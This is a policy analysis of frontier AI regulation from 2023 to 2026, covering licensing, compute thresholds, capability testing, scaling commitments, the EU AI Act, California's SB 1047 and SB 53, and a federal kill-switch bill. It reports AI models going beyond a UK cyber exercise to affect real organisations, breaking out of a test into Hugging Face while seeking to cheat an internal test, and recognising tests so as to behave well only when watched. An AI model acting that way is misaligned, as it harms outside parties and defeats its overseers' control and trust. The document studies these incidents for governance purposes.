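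More detailed work on licensing came later. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) lists three studies of its feasibility and legal design, at least two of them published in 2024. A licensing agency set up in the summer of 2023 would have had no agreed standards to judge applicants by, so the proposal was premature. Unlike Anderljung and colleagues, Altman somewhat oversold it at the hearing, since he said the agency could ensure compliance with safety standards, which did not yet exist.

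Congress passed no licensing law. Two years after his first appearance, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. But the idea returned in part in 2026. In April, OpenAI's rival Anthropic restricted the release of a model called Mythos, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the government's response. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said the administration was considering an order under which companies would release such models only "after they've been proven safe". The June order only invited companies to give the government early access, but the same month officials used export controls to restrict Mythos and another Anthropic model. An analysis on the website Lawfare in October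 called the result a de facto licensing system. If that is right, the government gained the power to hold back a model without the statute and agreed standards that Anderljung and colleagues had thought it would need.

### Why 10^26 and 10^25

A law that covers only frontier models needs a way to identify them, preferably before they are built. One way is a compute threshold, which applies a rule to any model trained with more than a set number of calculations. The American order set the threshold at 10^26 calculations, and the AI Act set it at 10^25, a tenth as many.

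Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the time, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Ten thousand A100s would need about a year to reach the American threshold and a little over five weeks to reach the European one. Real training runs take longer because chips seldom work at full speed.

*Frontier AI Regulation* gave the figure of 10^26 only as an example, in its appendix. The paper made no definite recommendation, and it estimated that so much computing would cost around $100 million or more, which would exempt universities and small firms. Three months later, the executive order used the same figure. Public estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, so the American threshold was above every known model, and the order told the Commerce Department to replace it with a better-considered one. The European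 threshold was low enough to include GPT-4. According to CSIS, the order's threshold served as a benchmark for the European negotiators, who were working on their own chapter at about the same time.

The proposal was outlined a few months after the shock. There was good evidence that more computing power makes models more capable, but very little about the level at which they become dangerous.

One of the 24 authors, Sara Hooker, became the best-known critic of such thresholds. She argued in 2024 that the relationship between computing and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and that fixed thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes up her criticism and lists several ways around a threshold. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or improve a finished model using less than 1 per cent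 of the computing that went into training it. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computing would. A model just below the European threshold could perform like one trained with up to 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the American threshold.

Models can also use more computing power when they answer a question, by reasoning at length or trying many solutions. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. The effect has limits, since a model of GPT-4's level could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal computing power. But if the threshold counted this computing, whether a model crossed it would depend on what each user did with the model, which a regulator could not know in advance.

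Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is an "imperfect proxy for risk". They defend it as an initial filter because a developer can estimate it before training, a cloud provider can check it, and it rises with the developer's budget. A model that exceeds a compute threshold should get a closer look, and the results should determine which precautions it needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same position and warns against using compute to decide how much risk is acceptable. Heim and Koessler think Hooker misdescribed the existing rules, which mostly used thresholds as filters.

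This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because a mistake only leads to some unnecessary testing, but it works less well for the complaint that they miss dangerous ones, which never get the closer look. The EU's AI Office can partly remedy this by designating a smaller model as posing "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, but it must first learn that the model is dangerous.

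Heim and Koessler's advice to count only the computing used in the main training run has become outdated. They gave it because later refinement usually took about 1 per cent as much computing as the main run, and at most 14 per cent. By mid-2025, xAI was presenting Grok 4 as having used roughly as much computing for later training as for the main run. The AI Act's preamble, which Heim and Koessler criticised on this point, counts both.

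Thresholds survived all the same:

| Rule | Operations | Further condition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | None | Notify the government, share test results, report on security |
| EU AI Act, most demanding tier | 10^25 | None, and the AI Office can add smaller models | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents, protect against theft |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | 10^26 | Developer's yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents |

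The revenue test in the state laws exempts small developers more directly than a high compute threshold does. There is no agreement on whether to raise or lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler note that more efficient training is a reason to lower it, while evidence that covered models are safe, or many small developers crossing it, would be a reason to raise it. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers often keep their training compute secret. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, including 81 above 10^26, which could strain regulators.

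Researchers in the field mostly avoided overselling their proposals. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) called many of its own mechanisms "sketches" and warned that technical progress would weaken them. Legislators then adopted a placeholder as a standard, and others later copied it.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

All of these rules work only if someone can examine a model and find out whether it is dangerous. In early 2023 a small group that later became METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested early versions of GPT-4. It found them ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring money or computers without help. OpenAI then changed the model before release, so the result did not strictly apply to the version the public used.

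Anderljung and colleagues wrote that most tests at the time consisted of choosing an undesirable behaviour and trying to provoke it by various improvised methods. A successful attempt proved that the model was capable of the behaviour, but a failed one was much weaker evidence that it wasn't, since a more skilful tester or a later improvement to the model might have brought out the ability. They listed what good tests would need, including consistent methods, little reliance on the tester's judgement, and safety for the outside world, and acknowledged that existing methods lacked many of these qualities.

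In the week of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes to develop tests and try them on new models. This was a sensible way to adopt an immature technique, because it did not commit anyone to treating the results as proof. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, judged the institutes the main success of the period because they built expertise and credibility without making many enemies. Both have survived under new names, as the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. By mid-2026 the American centre had agreements to examine models from five leading developers before release.

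The tests now find real problems, but they have also caused some. In 2026 the British institute asked Mythos 5, a later version of Mythos, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, which was normal practice, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. The institute no longer tests in this way. The incident revealed more about the model's behaviour than most of the 2023 tests could have, but the exercise did not meet those tests' requirement that testing be safe to perform.

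Companies also use test results to argue that their models are safe. In 2026 Anthropic began to publish long risk reports, and METR reviewed them. In May METR (2026) found that the first report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI automating AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long. Its section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, makes eight linked claims, the first being that models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. The report lists several limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and so behave well only when someone is checking.

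*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and that the best task-based tests of research ability were no longer informative because the models did too well on them.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of that section. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them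 think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

This kind of reassurance weakens as models become more capable. The review was also light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report of Anthropic, which could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

METR had much better access for two assessments published in November, but could tell the public less. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automating AI research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to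 take a good deal on trust.

In 2023 it was too early to base licensing on testing, but reasonable to fund it. Tests have improved in the three years since, but so have the models, and no evaluator can yet show that a model is "proven safe," in Hassett's phrase.

### Promises to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into levels of danger and set out the safeguards each level required. If a model reached a level before its safeguards were ready, the company would pause training. METR, under its earlier name, had helped develop the idea and promoted it to other developers. The policy appeared after ChatGPT's release but six weeks before the Bletchley summit, for which the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. OpenAI released a similar framework in December, and Google DeepMind released one in May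 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. Twenty companies had signed by the time CSIS wrote about the commitments.

In 2023 nobody had experience with promises to tighten safeguards as AI models became more dangerous. These promises relied on immature tests, and Anthropic had not yet defined the higher danger levels in its policy. Its board could also change the policy, so it was a mistake to treat the policy as binding. The policy did have some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons.

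In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors did, though it kept some safeguards and added regular risk reports. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that such commitments made little sense while rivals raced ahead. Anthropic also said that its tests had often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a danger level, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. The uncertain test results support the view that the promise was premature, since it depended on measurements that nobody could make reliably. Kaplan's reason concerns competition, which was foreseeable in 2023. A promise to stop becomes much harder to keep as the company gets closer to the danger.

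By then legislators had made company frameworks the basis of state law. CSIS compared nine bills, codes and commitments and found that all called for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce risks. This suited both sides because the leading companies already did most of it. But the laws in California and New York let companies decide most of a framework's content, including what they will do when a model becomes too dangerous. A developer can therefore remove a promise to pause and still comply, as long as it publishes and follows the new framework. According to its August report, Anthropic had changed two of its own danger thresholds since the previous report.

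Published frameworks also differ from practice. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for capabilities linked to large-scale harms such as biological attacks. A separate tracker of the Seoul commitments gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. Advocates of stricter rules produced both assessments, but they used the companies' own disclosures.

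### European duties without standards

The AI Act became law in August 2024 without many of its technical details. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or form part of a medical device. Providers must make these systems suitably accurate, robust and open to human oversight, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy for a recruitment tool. The Commission had asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn such duties into technical specifications. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the law. The standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline, so companies did not know how to satisfy duties due to start in August 2026.

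In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review reported that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. It postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover.

The late additions on general-purpose models had the same gap. According to CSIS, the four duties for the most powerful models are broadly worded because legislators thought the technology was too new for detailed rules. They left the specifics to a voluntary code of practice, which experts drafted in about ten months with input from companies and campaigners. The code appeared in July 2025, three weeks before the duties took effect on schedule.

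The Act's hurried rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule, while the Commission had to postpone the high-risk rules it had been preparing since 2021. Haste in 2023 cannot explain this difference. General-purpose models had few developers, some of whom already followed similar practices, and the drafting group could settle for less than a formal standard, whereas the high-risk rules cover thousands of companies in many industries. The new code may also be easier to sign than to enforce, because it lets developers skip outside evaluation if their model is similar to one already considered safe or if they cannot find qualified evaluators.

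For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European AI experts in mid-2024, very few of them from industry. The experts broadly agreed that whether AI regulation lasted would depend more on how it was implemented and enforced than on its technical details or scope. The delay supports this view, but it also suggests that missing technical details can stop enforcement from starting.

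Watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-generated content, are another example of policymakers taking up an idea before the tools were ready. Those in the United States, Britain, the EU and the G7 all did so in 2023 or soon afterwards. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) found it unclear whether existing methods could achieve what policymakers wanted, or would keep working as AI improved.

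### Premature, or abandoned?

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, after promising to do so during his campaign. The order had lasted less than fifteen months. The Commerce Department had proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but never completed them. Grok 3, the earliest of the three models that Epoch placed above the order's threshold, came out the month after the repeal.

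Three weeks later France hosted the successor to the Bletchley meeting and called it the AI Action Summit. Vice-President JD Vance told the audience, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." India held the next one in 2026 as the AI Impact Summit.

Leicht, writing shortly before the repeal, thought advocates had asked for too much too early. Binding rules imposed immediate burdens to protect against systems that did not yet exist, which made the rules unpopular and gave opponents a reason to organise. He also thought that warnings had damaged the advocates' credibility. Policy organisations usually stated their uncertainty carefully, but after short meetings and press coverage, people mainly remembered the frightening scenarios. Some decision-makers came to see AI-assisted biological weapons as more urgent than the evidence justified, and trusted the advocates less when later studies found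 limited risk from the models of the day. A risk can be oversold in this way even when the original document is accurate. Leicht would have used the surge of interest to build up the safety institutes, and pushed for binding rules later, when the dangers were easier to see.

He conceded that his argument would be less persuasive if dangerous abilities arrived suddenly, without smaller accidents as warnings. His list of abilities that did not yet exist included large-scale assistance with cyberattacks. Sixteen months later, Anthropic was holding back Mythos for that reason. The forecasts were therefore better than the "premature" reading implies, at least for hacking. A licensing system begun in 2023 might have had time to develop standards, but it might equally have spent those years enforcing bad ones.

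In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone puts more weight on politics. She was a lead author on *Frontier AI Regulation*, so she has some stake in the question. She lists changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of international competition as possible reasons for the loss of interest, none of which concerns the merits of the proposals. Her advice, which fits Kingdon's account of policymaking, is to draft measures that have no chance now so that they are ready when an AI incident revives demand.

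The political explanation is the better one for the executive order. Trump's administration objected to the burden on innovation and did not wait to see whether reporting above 10^26 operations was useful. That explanation fits licensing less well, because licensing's own proponents had said that the standards and tests were missing. Both explanations apply to Anthropic's promise to pause.

Which proposals survived also depended partly on political support, which did not always go to the measures that would have produced the best evidence. CSIS observes that the most burdensome state proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled existing company practice became law. An early version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation of frontier models, which might have shown whether the companies' frameworks worked. Legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. Illinois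 adopted a similar requirement in 2026, with the first independent audits due in 2028.

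## California's two attempts at a frontier AI law

Most of the leading American AI developers are headquartered in California, so a state law there can regulate them even when Congress does nothing. In 2024 the state legislature passed a safety bill for frontier models, but the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it. He signed a milder one a year later. Few proposals written after a shock are revised and tried again, and comparing these two bills shows what changed in the year between them.

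### The first bill

State Senator Scott Wiener published an outline in September 2023, ten months after the release of ChatGPT, and introduced the full text, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), the following February. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill and helped draft it: Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. Although they wrote it after policymakers' demand for proposals had surged, they took its compute threshold from Biden's executive order, and its safety protocols resembled the frameworks that companies had begun to publish.

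SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) later summarised what the bill would have required of developers. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have set auditing standards and updated the threshold. The state's Attorney General could have sued if a violation led to death, damage or an imminent threat to public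 safety.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress, not a state, should regulate frontier models. Companies such as Meta, which let anyone download their models, objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers or take responsibility for what strangers did with them. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, warned that the bill would damage open models and university research. Eight Californian members of Congress called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical" in a letter to Newsom, according to the news site Mission Local. Some investors claimed that start-up founders could go to prison, greatly exaggerating a provision about deliberate lies in documents sent to the state.

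Wiener compromised on several of these points. He limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, and he made anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model responsible for the result. In August 2024 he removed the provision about false statements and replaced a planned regulatory agency with the smaller board. He also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", a standard courts already apply in negligence cases. Anthropic, which had asked for some of these changes, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

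Supporters, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, replied that the leading companies had already promised similar tests, and that no ordinary start-up spends $100 million on training one model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the bill mostly asked a developer to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That was true of the protocols, but not of the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. The ban and the audit requirement were premature, because in 2024 nobody had a reliable test for such a risk and there were few qualified auditors. By contrast, a company running a model on its own computers could already arrange to switch it off.

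### Reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill's requirements did not depend on how people used a model, and would apply strict standards "to even the most basic functions". He wrote that any California law must rest on "empirical evidence and science". But he accepted that there was a problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

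His first two objections are hard to reconcile, because the danger of small models would be a reason to cover more developers, while a focus on risky uses would be a reason to leave many large models alone. His demand for evidence was more persuasive, given the state of testing at the time. He also noted in his message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and he may have given that more weight than his formal reasons suggest. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto "a setback for responsible AI development around the world".

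### The expert working group

Newsom asked three people to lead a study: Li, who had opposed the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Academics and think-tank researchers did most of the writing, and ten of the thirteen writers and editors worked at Stanford. The draft, published in March 2025, received more than 60 comments. Industry, academia and campaign groups each sent at least a quarter of them.

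The resulting paper, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 17 June and endorsed no bill. It reviewed existing research and compared AI with earlier technologies rather than testing models. Its account of the science relied mainly on an international review by 96 experts, which had found clear evidence of harms such as scams and biased decisions, and growing but incomplete evidence on AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

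The report also described evidence that had emerged since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists in one evaluation, and OpenAI said its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early-warning level for assisting cyberattacks. Other evidence indicated that models could often detect when they were being tested. These findings came largely from the companies, and none showed large-scale harm, but they made the dangers less speculative than in 2024.

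Bommasani and colleagues recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose what they know and outsiders check it. Fourteen major developers had averaged only 31 per cent on an index for openness about how they reduced risks. The report therefore recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices, security and pre-release testing. It also recommended legal protection for independent researchers, because many companies' terms of service let them ban or sue people who probe their models for flaws. Finally, it proposed an incident-reporting system, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. The list of reportable events should be narrow at first, so that officials could handle the number of reports, and officials should review it regularly.

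Bommasani and colleagues concluded from the early internet's security problems that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely". Researchers had warned about weak computer security since the 1970s, but the internet's designers built it for a small, trusting community. In 1988 a student's runaway program, the Morris worm, disabled or slowed 5 to 10 per cent of connected machines within a day. By then the insecure design was difficult to replace. Bommasani and colleagues also concluded that inaction on AI could be extremely harmful if the most worried experts were right.

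The example supports building safety in early, but early laws can also be hard to change, as the report acknowledged. The report's other main cases, tobacco and fossil fuels, are industries that governments regulated too late, and its shorter ones, such as seat belts, are regulations that worked. It includes no rushed measure that failed, such as the swine flu programme, so its choice of cases makes acting early look safer than it is.

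### The second bill

Wiener's new bill, SB 53, at first contained only whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster for researchers. In July 2025, three weeks after the report came out, his office announced much broader duties in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Legislators narrowed these duties in September, and the Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

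| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; after serious harm or an imminent threat, penalties up to 10% of the cost of training computing, 30% for repeat violations | No new duty to prevent harm; up to $1 million for failing to publish, report or follow one's own framework |
| Shutdown capability | Compulsory for copies the developer controls | None |
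| Audits | Yearly, by an outside auditor | None; developers describe how they use outside assessors |
| Published framework | Safety protocol, with a redacted public copy | Public framework with yearly review, plus a report on each new model |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Only employees who work on serious safety risks |

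SB 1047 would have allowed a $10 million penalty for a first violation involving a model whose computing cost $100 million. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company subject to its main duties. But SB 1047's penalties mostly depended on harm or an imminent threat, whereas a company can violate SB 53 by ignoring its own published framework.

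### Evidence and bargaining

Better evidence alone would probably have produced a stricter second bill, since the new findings about biological and cyber risks were more worrying than the old ones. But the better evidence helps explain why SB 53 requires companies to show how they judge risk, instead of making the state decide which risks are unreasonable. Several additions to the bill also closely follow the working group. Members of the public can report incidents. Large developers must tell the state about risks from models they use internally, which matters because a model can cause harm before release. State officials must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and companies covered.

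Most of the later cuts came from bargaining. The committee's analysis lists the September amendments and gives their purpose as "to address opposition concerns". Legislators reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and made companies' assessments of internal risks confidential. They also removed contractors, including outside testers and auditors, from the whistleblower protections.

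They also deleted the requirement for annual outside audits. According to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, those audits would have begun only in 2030, to give a new profession time to develop. That later start had already addressed the shortage of auditors, which was a good objection to SB 1047. The deletion also went against the working group's emphasis on independent checks.

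The choice of which companies SB 53 would cover departed even further from the evidence. The bill kept the compute threshold, and legislators raised its revenue test from $100 million a year to $500 million. The working group had advised against using compute thresholds alone and against conventional measures of company size, because a small firm can build a powerful model. Business groups quoted that advice in their objections to SB 53. Newsom had vetoed the earlier bill partly because it focused on large developers, but the law he signed focused on them even more narrowly.

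The narrower definition of an incident has more support in the report, which favoured starting with a short list. But it also suggested letting officials expand the list as they learned more, whereas SB 53 leaves that to the legislature.

Bargaining was probably also necessary for any law to pass. Anthropic supported SB 53 and praised it for requiring disclosure instead of what the company called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year.

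### The first year

Little information is public so far because the state's first summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027. The clearest test of the law came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped human control and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models were looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal test.

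Pho (2026) writes in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and property damage only if a single incident costs more than $1 billion. A model's deception can qualify without injury, but only if it is aimed at the developer's controls and clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 would also have covered a model acting on its own in a way that increased the risk of critical harm, so the attack would probably have qualified. Wiener said Newsom should have signed that bill.

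On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the order revived parts of the vetoed bill, including the shutdown requirement, often called a "kill switch". Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, adds that agencies had two months to make recommendations on compulsory independent checks, auditors working inside companies, and wider incident reporting. On 18 November, the governor's office announced its next steps on mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

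The shutdown requirement fits the pattern Kingdon described. It was ready by 2026 because legislators had drafted it, opponents had criticised it and Wiener had amended it two years before an incident made it attractive again. The veto delayed the requirement, but the earlier work was still useful.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before Wiener expanded SB 53. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that the two bills closely matched. The version the legislature passed allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and lowered the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.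 The Act takes effect in January 2027.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, two years before the ones California deleted would have started. All three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's compromise has spread, and Illinois has gone beyond it, although Congress could still override these laws.

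### A sounder law or a weaker one

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, makes the case for the delay. It describes a dilemma in which acting too early can entrench rules that do not work, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 eases this by making companies produce evidence that legislators can use next time. Scott Singer was the lead writer of both this report and the working group's, and Cuéllar, a co-author of this one, has since joined Anthropic, so it is not a detached assessment. It still concedes that California must strengthen outside evaluation and make sure officials hear enough about serious incidents.

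Winshell (2025) took the opposite view in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, arguing that lobbying had weakened the bill and led to the loss of important safety and liability provisions. In a later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), he argued that the late amendments left too few people eligible for protection. An engineer who discovers a danger outside their own job may not be covered, although California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report illegal conduct.

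The first view is right about the duty to judge unreasonable risk, which SB 1047 would have imposed before anyone knew how to carry it out. It is less convincing about the September cuts, because a law meant to produce evidence works badly if a company doesn't have to report that its models have attacked another firm. The year of study also did little to inform those cuts. Legislators amended the bill on 5 September 2025 and held the final vote eight days later, and the committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

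## The United States Congress and AI in 2026

At the start of 2026, Congress had passed no law on frontier models, and the White House's main response to the subject was to try to override state laws. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), officials who had dismissed the national security risks of AI for months began to take them seriously in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find software vulnerabilities on its own.

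At the start of June, President Donald Trump signed the order inviting companies to give the government early access to new models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The company could not check its users' nationality on that scale, so it withdrew the models everywhere until 1 July. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view that the government had enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules on when to use it. Later in July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had got into outside systems during tests.

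By September even the companies were talking about slowing down. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) quoted a call for "extreme caution" from OpenAI's chief scientist and asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. A poll cited in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) found that six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and that half wanted a pause. Because a new shock came every month or two, a bill drafted after one shock was often ready for the next.

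### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. Politico linked the two events in its headline, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). But the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made the intrusion public (Virtualization & Cloud Review, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*).

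The sponsors probably had the June episode in mind when they wrote it. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, complained that Washington "had to improvise with a blunt trade instrument" against Anthropic and had no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. The idea predates that episode, since California's vetoed 2024 bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

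The posted draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It covers a company only if the company offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would therefore not cover a developer that kept its models entirely for internal use.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from running, cut off all its users or a single suspicious account, and shut it down completely. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security. After determining that such an incident had occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company could appeal, but it would have to obey the order during the appeal, and defying it could cost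 $20 million a day.

This shutdown duty, like the one in California's vetoed bill, was ready to adopt, at least for models that a company runs on its own servers. The timetable was less sensible, because the department would have 90 days to write the binding rules on shutdown capability but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down. Companies could face the requirement three months before the government offered any guidance on how to meet it.

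### The exemption for tests

Reps. Lieu and Moran cited the Hugging Face break-in and the June action against Anthropic when they announced their bill to require a kill switch (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). They said the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", but the posted draft does not clearly cover either one.

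It defines four kinds of incident:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the draft calls a loss-of-control scenario.

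All of these count only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its flaws. OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity test on its models when they broke out, so the company would apparently not have had to report the break-in, and the Secretary could not have issued an order in response. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* also noted that the event might not qualify.

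A lawyer could argue the opposite, because the draft describes red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. Hugging Face's servers were not a controlled environment, so the test arguably ended when the models got out. But the draft does not define "other structured testing", and a company facing fines of up to $2 million a day for failing to report would have a strong reason to read those words broadly.

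Some exemption is necessary because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour so they can correct it. If every test that provoked it counted as a federal incident, they would have a reason to test less. The sponsors could have protected testing by exempting only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. OpenAI itself later proposed a rule that would cover the gap. Lehane wrote that a developer should have to notify any organisation whose protected systems its models enter without permission, including "during development or evaluation".

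The draft fails to cover the Anthropic case for a different reason. The Commerce Department acted because it thought the models' safeguards were too weak to prevent a catastrophe, and the draft's list of incidents does not include weak safeguards. Lieu says the emergency power applies to any model "that poses a catastrophic risk", but the draft lets the Secretary use it only after an incident has occurred.

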